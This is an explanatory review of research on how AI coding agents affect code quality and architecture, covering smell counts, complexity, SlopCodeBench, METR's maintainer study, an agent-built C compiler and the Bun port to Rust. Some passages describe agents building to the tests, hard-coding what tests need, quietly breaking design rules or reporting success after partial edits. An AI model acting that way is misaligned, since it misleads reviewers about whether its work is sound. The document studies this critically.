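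Because projects adopted agents in different months, the researchers used data from the comparison projects and from the adopters before adoption to predict what each adopter would have looked like without agents. They then compared the prediction with what happened.

This method removes lasting differences between projects, such as one team being more careful than another, but not the effects of a change that arrives at the same time as the agents. For example, a new lead developer might introduce agents and also tidy up the packages, and the tidying would hide any harm from the agents. The method also assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had adopted agents. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups did follow similar trends in the months before adoption.

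### Why smells per thousand lines fell

Larsen and Moghaddam's main measure, the number of smells per thousand lines of code, fell by 6.7% after adoption (p = 0.004). It fell because the amount of code grew by 12.8% (p = 0.003) while the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). The drop is therefore not evidence that agents improved the architecture.

A project with 45,000 lines, about the average in the study, and the median density of three smells per thousand lines would have 135 smells. The increases that Larsen and Moghaddam estimated, 1.1% in smells and 12.8% in lines, would bring it to about 136 smells in 50,760 lines. Its density would fall by about 10%, to 2.69 smells per thousand lines.

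The published figure is smaller because the researchers added one to every density before taking logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so this let them keep projects without smells, but it also makes a change look smaller. In the example, 3.00 and 2.69 become 4.00 and 3.69, and the fall shrinks from 10% to 8%. When the researchers left out the zeros and used plain logarithms, the fall was 13.0%. That is larger than the fall worked out by hand, presumably because it covers fewer snapshots and because the 1.1% and 12.8% also come from models that add one.

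None of these figures means that anyone untangled the code. A reviewer of the example project would still have the same cycles to deal with and nearly 6,000 more lines to search. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that any measure per thousand lines can mislead in this way if agents make the code grow. The same caution applies to Deng and colleagues' finding that larger AI-written applications had fewer vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

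The result is still mildly encouraging, because the number of smells would also have risen by about 12.8% if the new code had contained them at the same rate as the old code. One possible reason it didn't is that a new feature in its own package can't create a cycle between packages unless an older package also depends on it.

### How much weight can the result bear?

The estimated number of smells hardly changed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so the study could have missed a considerable increase.

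The total is also a poor measure of three of the four smells, because snapshots contained an average of 333 cyclic dependencies and fewer than ten of each other kind. More than half of those cycles were between classes, and these usually matter less to an architecture reviewer than cycles between packages, which are larger units. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, which would be significant in a single test (p = 0.032) but not after correcting for testing four kinds of smell (p = 0.128). If later studies confirm the rise, it could mean that agents tend to import code from packages that are likely to change.

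The largest systems are underrepresented in Larsen and Moghaddam's study. They started with 90 pairs of projects and lost 29 projects, mostly because Arcan failed on every snapshot of a project. These failures were concentrated among the largest projects, partly because Arcan ran out of memory. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing projects, the fall in density would be only 2.3%, which chance could explain. The remaining projects average 45,000 lines, far smaller than the million-line systems that reviewers find hardest to read.

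### The code itself became more complicated

Three related studies used the same method to measure code instead of architecture. All three used SonarQube, a static analysis program that warns about likely bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code. It also scores cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard the code is for a person to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) studied 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied agents that submit whole pull requests, and separated 401 projects where such an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026) reanalyzed nearly all of those projects by whether they contained written guidance for AI tools.

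| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Agent was the first AI tool | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Already used an AI editor | −6.3% (not significant) | +19.0% (not significant) | +42.9% |
| Agent first, no written guidance | +48.1% | +24.1% | +52.7% |
| Agent first, with written guidance | +68.7% | +14.0% | +26.7% |

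The last two columns are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. He et al. attribute much of the increase in warnings under Cursor to this growth. In a second model that accounted more closely for codebase size and each project's recent history, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. This suggests that, in codebases of the same size, code written with Cursor produced about as many warnings as other code but was somewhat harder to follow.

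Larsen and Moghaddam cite the Cursor results as evidence that code quality per line fell, because warnings rose by 30% and lines of code by only 28.6%. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added each month, not in the size of the codebase, so the two percentages can't be compared this way. The second model is a better guide, and under it the code and architecture results seem to conflict less than they do in the headline figures.

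Code growth may not fully explain the rise in complexity. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity rose by 42.9% even though the number of lines added didn't rise. However, complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before their first agent pull request, so something else may have started the increase. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences weaken their results.

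Cursor adopters added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Models by He and colleagues suggest that these problems also slow later development, but the researchers say the slowdown is probably too large for that to be the only cause. They add that some developers may have become frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

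### Does written guidance help?

A context file is a text file that describes for agents how a project is built and what its rules are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted a project as guided if it contained a context file or a similar aid, such as coding standards or settings for an AI tool. Complexity rose about half as much in guided projects as in the others, although the guided projects added more code.

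There are several reasons to doubt that adding guidance is an easy remedy. The researchers classified projects by what they contained in November 2025, at the end of the study. Of the 182 guided projects in which an agent came first, only seven (3.8%) had committed a guidance file before the month they adopted agents, so most of the guidance was added with the agents or after them. Guided projects were also more popular and more active, and their teams may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Some teams, however, may have written rules because their code was deteriorating, which would make guidance look less useful than it is.

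The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues show that complexity rose significantly in each group, but not that it rose more in one than in the other. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference in complexity and about 0.4 for the difference in warnings. This calculation treats the two estimates as independent, which they aren't quite, because both groups are compared with the same projects. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for further study.

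Even if guidance reduces complexity, it may do nothing for architecture. A rule such as "always use named constants" will prevent some warnings without affecting which package depends on which. The researchers recorded only whether guidance files existed, not whether their contents were specific or correct. In a separate sample of company repositories, teams never changed 73.8% of these files after committing them, so a file that describes the architecture may become outdated.

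### How code can worsen while smell counts stay level

Complexity and smells measure different things. Suppose an agent keeps adding special cases to the shop's discount calculator until it has twenty nested conditions. The function becomes hard to follow, but its imports stay the same, so no smell appears. An agent could also create a cycle, which is a smell, by adding a single import line, without raising the complexity score. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. Nobody has tested this suggestion, but it fits the finding by Esposito and colleagues that a third of static-analysis warnings never coincide with a smell.

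The contrast could also be due to differences between the projects studied, not between code and architecture. Larsen and Moghaddam's adopters were Java projects with an average age of more than six years. Half of the Cursor adopters were less than a year and a half old, and their most common language was TypeScript. An old project has an established structure for an agent to follow, and its maintainers may be more likely to reject a change that doesn't fit. Researchers would need to run both Arcan and SonarQube on the same projects to separate these explanations.

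Six months may also be too short to show the full effect. In Larsen and Moghaddam's data, the density of smells was 5.5% lower one month after adoption and 9.5% lower after six months, with no sign of leveling off. Density could still rise later, for example when developers start connecting features that agents had built separately. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), warns of a feedback loop in which agents and people copy existing patterns, including bad ones. This is an opinion based on its client work, but if it is right, the damage would start slowly and then accelerate.

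A more basic limitation is that a system can depart from its intended design without having any of the four smells. For example, the shop's export adds a direct dependency from the user interface to the data layer, which the team's rule forbids. This creates no cycle, because the data layer doesn't depend on the user interface. It isn't an unstable dependency either, because the data layer depends on nothing else in the shop and now has one more part depending on it, which Arcan counts toward stability. No component becomes oversized or a hub, so Arcan would report no new smell. It would also miss the four error styles, because they don't affect dependencies.

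Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that they did not measure erosion itself. To do so, they would have had to compare each project's code with its intended architecture, which few open-source projects write down. Ghimire and Damian did check commits against written dependency rules and found that agent-assisted commits broke them somewhat more often, but there were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that agents quickly fill established projects with dependency cycles, but it doesn't show whether agents follow a project's intended design.

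### Decisions in new systems

The projects in Larsen and Moghaddam's study had chosen their frameworks and drawn most of their boundaries long before agents arrived. When an agent starts from nothing, it may make those choices itself. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this, in which an agent given only functional requirements meets all of them but "invents no architecture".

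Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which such choices happen without anyone reviewing them:

- Different models tend to produce differently structured code, so a developer who switches models may change the architecture without meaning to.
- Some agents divide a task among several sub-agents, and the way they divide it can determine the boundaries between modules.
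- Where a team has written no rules, agents fall back on patterns that were common in their training data.
- A project template, or an agent that generates a whole project from one request, settles the framework, the database and the login system all at once.
- The tool may determine how the new system connects to outside services.

The survey shows how these decisions can happen, but not how often they do or how often they turn out badly. Teams also copied templates and accepted default settings before agents existed. Konrad and colleagues consider it new that agents make such decisions quickly, without a record of the reasons, and deliver many of them together.

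For example, Konrad and colleagues used Claude Code with its default settings to build three customer-service chatbots, which all called the same language model when they ran. The first prompt asked for answers to product questions from a list of frequently asked questions. The second asked for replies in a fixed data format, with a check that each reply followed it. The third asked for tools to search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass a customer to a human.

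Some of the differences between the systems follow from the prompts. A chatbot with tools needs code that runs them and returns the results, and a format check needs a description of the format. Other parts look like the agent's own choices. The second system also retried failed requests and had a fallback reply, and the third stored its state in a database. Both are reasonable, but Konrad and colleagues mention neither in their short descriptions of the prompts. A reviewer who saw only the finished code couldn't tell which parts somebody had asked for.

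Konrad and colleagues present the chatbots as an illustration, not as proof. To isolate the agent's own choices, someone would have to run the same prompt many times, then vary the wording while keeping the required features the same. If the database appeared in only half the runs, that would show the prompt didn't require it.

A later study, *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026), measured the effect of wording more carefully, comparing changes to two architectures under four kinds of instruction with eleven measures of structure. Instructions altered the structure of one architecture but not the other, which changed only when an AI reviewer considered which pieces of code belonged together. A team therefore can't assume that an instruction that kept one system tidy will do the same for another.

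Agents' defaults may also make new systems more alike. Konrad and colleagues note that three popular app builders, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all use React, TypeScript and Tailwind by default. This helps reviewers, who can apply what they learned from one system to the next. But a vulnerability in one of these shared components could affect many systems at once, including some whose owners don't know they use it.

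## What can be wrong with a design when every test passes?

Projects that adopt coding agents differ in age, language and team, so it is hard to tell which of their structural problems the agents caused. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving several agents the same task and inspecting what they build. They can then compare each program's behavior, which tests check, with its structure.

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Any code that produces the expected result passes, whatever its structure. Programmers rely on this when they refactor (restructure code without changing what it does). If a developer splits a shop's discount calculator into small functions and all the tests still pass, she can be fairly confident that the prices haven't changed. But the tests would also pass if she merged them back into one long function, so the results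 don't show which version will be easier to change.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which agents had to build a task manager whose services may not call each other and must communicate through an event bus, a shared channel for messages. When someone comments on a task, the person assigned to it should get a notification, but the comment service doesn't know who that person is and may not ask the task service. In the best versions, the code that receives web requests passed along the assigned person's identity with the comment. Other agents intercepted messages and sent them out again, or quietly broke the rule. A test that checks whether the notification arrives would pass for any design that delivers it, including one that breaks the rule.

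### Would a project accept the code?

METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often maintainers would accept code that passes its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, whose automatic grader runs tests from the original human fix. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the grader. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025.

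The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for differences in taste between maintainers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automatic grader scores.

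The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the patch didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Many rejections came from functional errors rather than style, according to the news site The Decoder. Better tests could have caught those errors, but they wouldn't have helped with working patches that were badly written.

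The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. People reviewing patches from newer agents may therefore see fewer that plainly don't work and more that work but don't fit the project.

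METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The changes were also tiny (the human fixes averaged about 17 lines), so few of them can have raised an architectural question.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request were written to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that is just as good. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem, so in this sample the tests erred mostly by accepting too much.

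According to Ghimire and Damian, *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a patch's test results are a poor guide to whether it respects the project's design constraints, and that agents often miss constraints that no test covers.

### Agents that have to live with their own code

A single patch doesn't show how much a poor design will hinder later changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents by having them extend their own programs repeatedly, across 36 problems divided into 196 steps. One problem is to build a code search tool that handles Python in the first step, adds JavaScript and C++ in the second, and adds Go, Rust and Java in the fifth. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it, while one that gave each language its own module only has to add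 modules.

At each step, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of its reasoning, and it never saw the tests. The requirements described only the program's behavior and left its structure to the agent. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models this way in Python and measured two kinds of decline.

They call the first one structural erosion, but it is not the gap between intended and actual architecture that other researchers call erosion. It measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complicated functions. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function then gets a "mass":

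mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose the shop's code consists of ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and a discount calculator with a complexity of 20 and 64 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. The calculator has a mass of 20 × √64 = 160, which is half of all the mass, so erosion is 50%. An agent now has to add ten conditions, and two different versions of the change could pass the same tests. If the agent puts all the conditions in the calculator, which grows to a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, the calculator's mass becomes 300 and erosion rises to 65%. If it instead writes five new functions of nine lines and two conditions each, erosion falls to 44%.

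The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with nearly identical blocks of code, and the agent never moved the shared code into its own function.

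Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 open-source Python repositories. The table gives the averages for the repositories and for successive models from two companies.

| Code by | Steps at which every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
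| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| Open-source repositories | not tested | 34% | 19% |

The human code was also more stable, with erosion rising in 53% of the repositories' histories and typically about a fifth as fast per step as in the agents' code. But each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a repository's history covers the changes between two sampled commits, which can be almost any amount of work. The agents' programs were new command-line tools and small services, while the repositories included major frameworks with many maintainers. The comparison would be fairer if people had built the same 36 programs under the same rules.

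The scores in the table's first column are low partly because a step counted only if all the tests from earlier steps still passed, so one early mistake could make later steps in the run fail too. Without those older tests, GPT 5.5's score rises to 28.1%. The erosion figures include both working and faulty programs, so they don't show how eroded the fully correct ones were.

### Do newer models write better-structured code?

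Code from the GPT models became much less eroded from one version to the next, while code from the Claude models became slightly more eroded. All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better or worse. A team can't assume that a newer model will write cleaner code, even if it passes more tests.

Ghimire and Damian also cite Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), who found that more capable models tend to write code that is more bloated and more tightly coupled (its parts depend more on each other). Neither correct behavior nor detailed prompts prevented this. GPT 5.5 seems to be an exception for bloat, since it passed the most tests on SlopCodeBench and had the lowest erosion and verbosity. The benchmark doesn't measure coupling, so it can't show whether GPT 5.5 is an exception there too. Its measures also wouldn't detect the problem with the shop's export,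 which is a short, simple function in the wrong layer.

Prompts made a difference in SlopCodeBench. One prompt listed wasteful habits for the agent to avoid. With it, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, which is below the average for the human repositories, and its verbosity fell from 32% to 21%. However, the share of steps at which it passed every test dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.3 Codex became tidier with no such loss. The baseline in each case was the model's best run with the ordinary prompt, so part of the drop in GPT 5.5's pass rate may be due to a lucky baseline. With the better prompts, the code started from a better level but usually got worse from step to step at about the same rate as before.

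It is less clear how much this decline harms later work. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, but later steps also involve more code and may be harder. To separate these causes, researchers could take an agent's program before the last step, make a tidier version that behaves identically, and have agents attempt the last step from both versions. If agents did no better with the tidier one, a reviewer would have less reason to worry about this kind of erosion, at least while agents do the maintenance.

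### When the structure is part of the task

In SlopCodeBench, agents chose their own structure. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, tested what happens when the task prescribes one. They asked agents to build the server side of a web application, which always had to accept the same requests and give the same replies. The simplest version of the task named only the web framework. Harder versions added up to three structural requirements:

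- a "clean architecture", which separates the code into layers
- a particular database
- an object-relational mapper, a library through which a program handles database rows as objects

The study used 80 such tasks in eight frameworks. The researchers ran the same behavioral tests on every version and automatically checked whether the agent had followed the required structure. A program that broke a structural requirement scored zero.

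With all the requirements in place, the pass rate on individual test checks fell by an average of 30 percentage points for the more capable combinations of model and agent software. One combination that used Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped from 73% to 28%. The most resilient, which used MiniMax-M2.5, lost 17 points and still passed 79% of the checks, but only 8% of its programs passed all of them.

Few of these programs failed because they broke the structural requirements. If violations had not been scored as zero, the average loss would have been 28 points instead of 30. Dente and colleagues examined 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, and only 1% failed because of a structural violation. In about 71%, the server started but behaved incorrectly, most often because of faulty database queries or misuse of the database library. The agents mostly followed the architect's requirements but wrote code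 that didn't work, so ordinary tests exposed most of these failures.

The 30-point drop also overstates the effect of architecture. On its own, the layered structure lowered the score by about 9 points and the mapper by less than 2. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered it by 19, but a database is both a structural choice and an extra component that has to work. People also make mistakes with databases, and the study had no human comparison.

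Dente and colleagues checked whether agents had similar trouble in existing code. They removed features of 164 to 2,604 lines from projects that already had layers, a database and a mapper, and asked agents to write them again. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in this test, got everything right in about half of the 20 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that some of its failures may have had nothing to do with structure.

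These results suggest how a project's structure could decay even when its tests are good. Satisfying both the tests and the architecture is harder for an agent than satisfying either alone. If the project runs its tests automatically but doesn't check its structure, the agent finds out immediately when it breaks the behavior but may never find out when it breaks the architecture. An agent that struggles to get data through the service layer could pass the test by reading the database directly, as the shop's export did. Dente and colleagues didn't test whether agents take such shortcuts when only the tests count.

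### Does it help to write the architecture down?

The agent described earlier, which met every functional requirement but invented no architecture, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the task-manager experiment. It built the system three times from a description of its features alone, and three times from a prose document that also described the components and their rules. On a scale of 1 to 10, an AI judge gave the results an average of 5.08 without the document and 8.42 with it.

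Much of that gap comes from how the judge scored the programs. Two of its four ratings were for following the architecture and obeying its rules, which the agent had not seen when it worked without the document. It scored 3 on both without the document and about 8 with it, but the difference was only about two points on completeness and code quality. Without the document, the agent built three systems that shared one data store and had no event bus, which may be a sensible design for so small a program. The experiment therefore shows that this agent could follow a written architecture, but not that the prescribed version is easier to change.

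An automatic check of the same systems rated those built without the document 96.8% compliant and the others 100% compliant, and reported no rule violations. A reviewer relying on both that check and the tests would have seen almost no difference between systems that the judge rated more than three points apart.

The other 90 of the 93 trials included architectural guidance and compared five ways of presenting it, including plain prose, diagrams and TypeScript interfaces, which declare in code what each part offers. The format made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6 but mattered more for most weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, implemented a third of the required web addresses when given prose and all of them when given interfaces. These results are early, because the trials covered only one small system and tested each combination of model and format three times. They suggest that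 teams using the strongest models can write their guidance in ordinary language.

Ghimire and Damian report that Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) also found that an architecture document helps a model write code that follows the intended design. But the studies they cite on context files give mixed results. One found that the files reduced the agents' running time, but others found little or no gain in completed tasks and a higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues report that agents follow explicit instructions well but don't benefit from general overviews of a repository. Zhang and colleagues found that prohibitions were the most useful kind of rule, and McMillan found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

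Most of those studies measured whether agents finished tasks, and a file could improve a system's structure without changing the completion rate. The findings on individual rules are more consistent. An agent can follow an explicit prohibition such as "The user interface must not import the data layer" without judging what good design is, but "keep the code maintainable" requires that judgment. Even with a good rule, someone has to check the result, especially after a long session.

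Feedback during the work may help agents more than written specifications alone. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer* cites a study called CodeSpec, in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when a program could check the architecture specifications as they worked, compared with 43.8% when the specifications were only text.

### What a reviewer can conclude from passing tests

Passing tests are good evidence that the code works in the cases they cover. A reviewer can therefore spend less time checking, for example, that a discount calculator adds up correctly, and more time on where the code belongs and what it depends on.

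Passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. In METR's study and in SlopCodeBench, people wrote the tests independently of the agent. In the shop, the agent wrote the export and its test together, so both relied on the same assumption that a manager would press the button. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed independent tests, and a reviewer has less reason to trust tests that came with the change.

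More tests would help with only some of these faults. A test run as a customer would expose the breach in the export, but it would pass once the agent added a permission check to the export, even if the query stayed in the user interface.

A reviewer can learn more about the structure by borrowing SlopCodeBench's method. She picks a change the owner is likely to want, has an agent make it in a throwaway copy of the code, and looks at what it had to edit. This is an ATAM scenario run on the real code instead of a diagram, and agents make it practical to try several. For the "please try again" message, a thorough agent would have to edit four features separately, which would reveal the four error styles. A less thorough agent might edit two of them and report success, so she should repeat the experiment and compare which files each attempt touched.

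## What can an expert learn from reading a large AI-written system?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that its agents had written in two weeks, along with the code's full history. Several people who had built compilers read or tested this one, so we can check some of their judgements against how it behaved.

### How agents built the compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a shared codebase. Each agent claimed a task, merged its work and started again in a fresh session. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

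The compiler could build the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that starts on three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini used. But the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free C compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features and fixes frequently broke older ones.

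Carlini left most of the design to the agents and put his own effort into the tests. But he required an intermediate representation, a structured form of the program that a compiler can improve before it produces instructions. He also told one agent to merge duplicate code, another to criticize the design and restructure it, and a third to maintain the documentation. He was therefore responsible for some of the order that readers later found in the code.

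### What Lattner read

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and worked on its C compiler, Clang. For *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) studied the commit history, design documents and notes on future plans. He doesn't say how much of the code he read.

Lattner found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture of a classic compiler. A parser turns the source code into a tree, the compiler converts the tree into an intermediate representation and improves that representation, and a code generator produces instructions for a particular processor. Many details, including the names of operations, came straight from LLVM. He was impressed that the agents had kept this structure coherent across all the parts. He saw nothing new in the result, which he compared to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might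 build early in a project.

Konrad and colleagues warned that agents fall back on common patterns when nobody gives them rules. This is useful in a compiler, because the common pattern is a good design that engineers have refined for decades.

### Signs of building to the tests

Lattner thought that several design choices showed the agents working to pass tests instead of building general solutions. *The Claude C compiler* (2026), a page of excerpts from his review, lists his examples:

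- **The optimizer rereads assembly text.** Assembly is the written form of processor instructions. By that stage the compiler has thrown away much of what it knew about the program, so it has to work it out again from the text. Lattner also found the code generators badly divided into parts.
- **The parser recovers poorly from errors.** When a programmer makes a mistake, a good compiler reports it clearly and carries on to look for others. Lattner also thought the parser handled some unusual code incorrectly.
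- **The compiler doesn't seem to read system headers.** These are files on the user's computer that declare standard functions, such as the one that prints text. Lattner believed that the agents had instead hard-coded whatever their tests needed.

He considered the last flaw the most serious. He took it as a sign that the compiler would not work well beyond its tests, and thought its bug tracker seemed to confirm this.

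The first report on that tracker looked damning because the "hello world" example from the project's own instructions failed to compile on some new Linux systems. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the fault to a fixed list of directories where the compiler looked for certain headers. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, but these systems had version 15 or later.

Lattner seems to have been wrong that the compiler doesn't read system headers. The error message pointed to line 34 of one, so the compiler had opened that file and read at least that far. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) also describes the compiler expanding system headers in its output. Lattner does seem to have been right that the agents had hard-coded things they shouldn't have.

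Lattner's point about the optimizer also needs qualifying. The compiler runs 15 optimization passes on its intermediate representation, according to the project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*. He was probably describing a later clean-up step that works on assembly.

The proposed fix for "hello world" shows the difference between reviewing a change and reviewing a design. figitaki added the missing versions to a fixed list and noted that detecting the installed version automatically would be more robust. A review written with Claude Code approved the change as clean, minimal and low-risk, which was fair. Several people objected to having a fixed list at all, because someone would have to extend it for each new version and unusual system.

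### Did the compiler work beyond its tests?

Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs, provided a better test of Lattner's prediction. They are used to find miscompilations, where a compiler accepts a valid program but silently produces one that behaves incorrectly. In results posted on the project's bug tracker, the compiler got 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen wrong.

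Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both tools, then ran YARPGen himself. He cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex agent fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations, and neither did the roughly 200,000 Csmith programs he ran next.

The Csmith result is more informative because Codex had worked only on failures that YARPGen found. If Codex had merely patched those cases, many Csmith programs would presumably still have failed. With no failures in 200,000 tests, the true failure rate for programs of this kind is probably below one in 67,000.

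Lattner was therefore right that the compiler worked poorly outside its original tests, but its design did not prevent agents from correcting it. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the architecture was too specialized to handle C in general, but he concluded that the compiler had been a fairly small number of changes away from looking correct, at least for the part of C that his tools cover. He still didn't consider it even a useful prototype by the standards of people who work on production compilers.

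Judging by Codex's summaries, six of the 11 bugs were in passes that work on the intermediate representation, and only one was in the step that rewrites assembly, where Lattner had seen the worst design. That bug does illustrate his concern. The optimizer merged a comparison with a later jump even though the program loaded another value in between, so the jump depended on the wrong value.

Two of the other fixes have a common cause. In both places, the compiler needed a number's type in C but looked up how it stored the number instead. Codex corrected each place separately. A design reviewer might ask whether other code makes the same mistake, and whether the lookup makes it an easy mistake to make, much as the shop's data layer makes it easy for callers to skip the permission check. Regehr said he didn't know whether the fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and he didn't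 want to study the code to find out.

Tests on real programs gave mixed results. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a Linux build without an error, but that the build failed at linking, the step that joins the results into one program. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, who used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration.

SQLite gave correct answers in the same tests, but took over two hours on a benchmark that an unoptimized GCC build finished in 10.3 seconds. One query, which ran 158,000 times slower, accounted for nearly all of that time. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to inefficient instructions, which it says made each repetition of a loop about four times slower, and to a further delay from the larger program. It claims that these delays compounded over a billion repetitions. But a loop that is ten times slower at each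 step is only ten times slower overall. GCC's build also answered the query in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion repetitions, so it must have used a faster method. A miscompilation might have made SQLite use a slow method that still gives the right answer, which a test that compares only answers would not detect.

### Porting half a million lines of Bun

Jarred Sumner had an advantage over Lattner because he had written the first version of his system, Bun, himself. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and includes tools for building and testing programs. In May 2026, he used agents to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which can prevent many of the memory errors Bun had.

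Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000 at public prices. The merged change added just over a million lines. Reading 400 lines an hour, 24 hours a day, he could have read only about a tenth of it in those 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

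He divided the checking as follows:

| What needed checking | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The rules for translating Zig into Rust | AI reviewers, then Sumner, who read them himself |
| Each change | At least two AI reviewers, working separately from the agent that wrote it |
| Whether Bun still behaved as before | Its existing tests, with over a million individual checks, on six platforms |
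| Whether the tests had really run | Sumner |
| Whether the AI reviewers were catching mismatches | Sumner, who also read "a lot of the code" beside the original |

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version. The agents skipped and deleted none of them.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a check looked almost the same in Zig and Rust, but the Rust compiler drops that kind of check from release builds, along with any work inside it. The dropped work included a step that developers needed for automatic page reloading. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed the difference.

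Another fault would have been easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. An agent had set a storage limit using a placeholder, which reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The comment beside it called the value a stand-in, which would have given any reader a reason to question it. A test would have needed an enormous project to reach the limit.

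Sumner's task was easier than a full architecture review because he had already settled most of the design and mainly had to judge whether the copy was faithful. The largest structural change was dividing the code into about 100 Rust packages, which required breaking circular dependencies. Agents decided where the affected code should go and recorded their decisions. Sumner describes this process but doesn't say how closely he reviewed the new package boundaries.

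Sumner says the Rust code feels very similar to the old code, and that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the new one. This is plausible because the agents kept the old structure, so the team's understanding of the program, which Naur calls its theory, still applies. But Sumner led the port, and developers who have to change the code over the next few years will be better judges of its maintainability.

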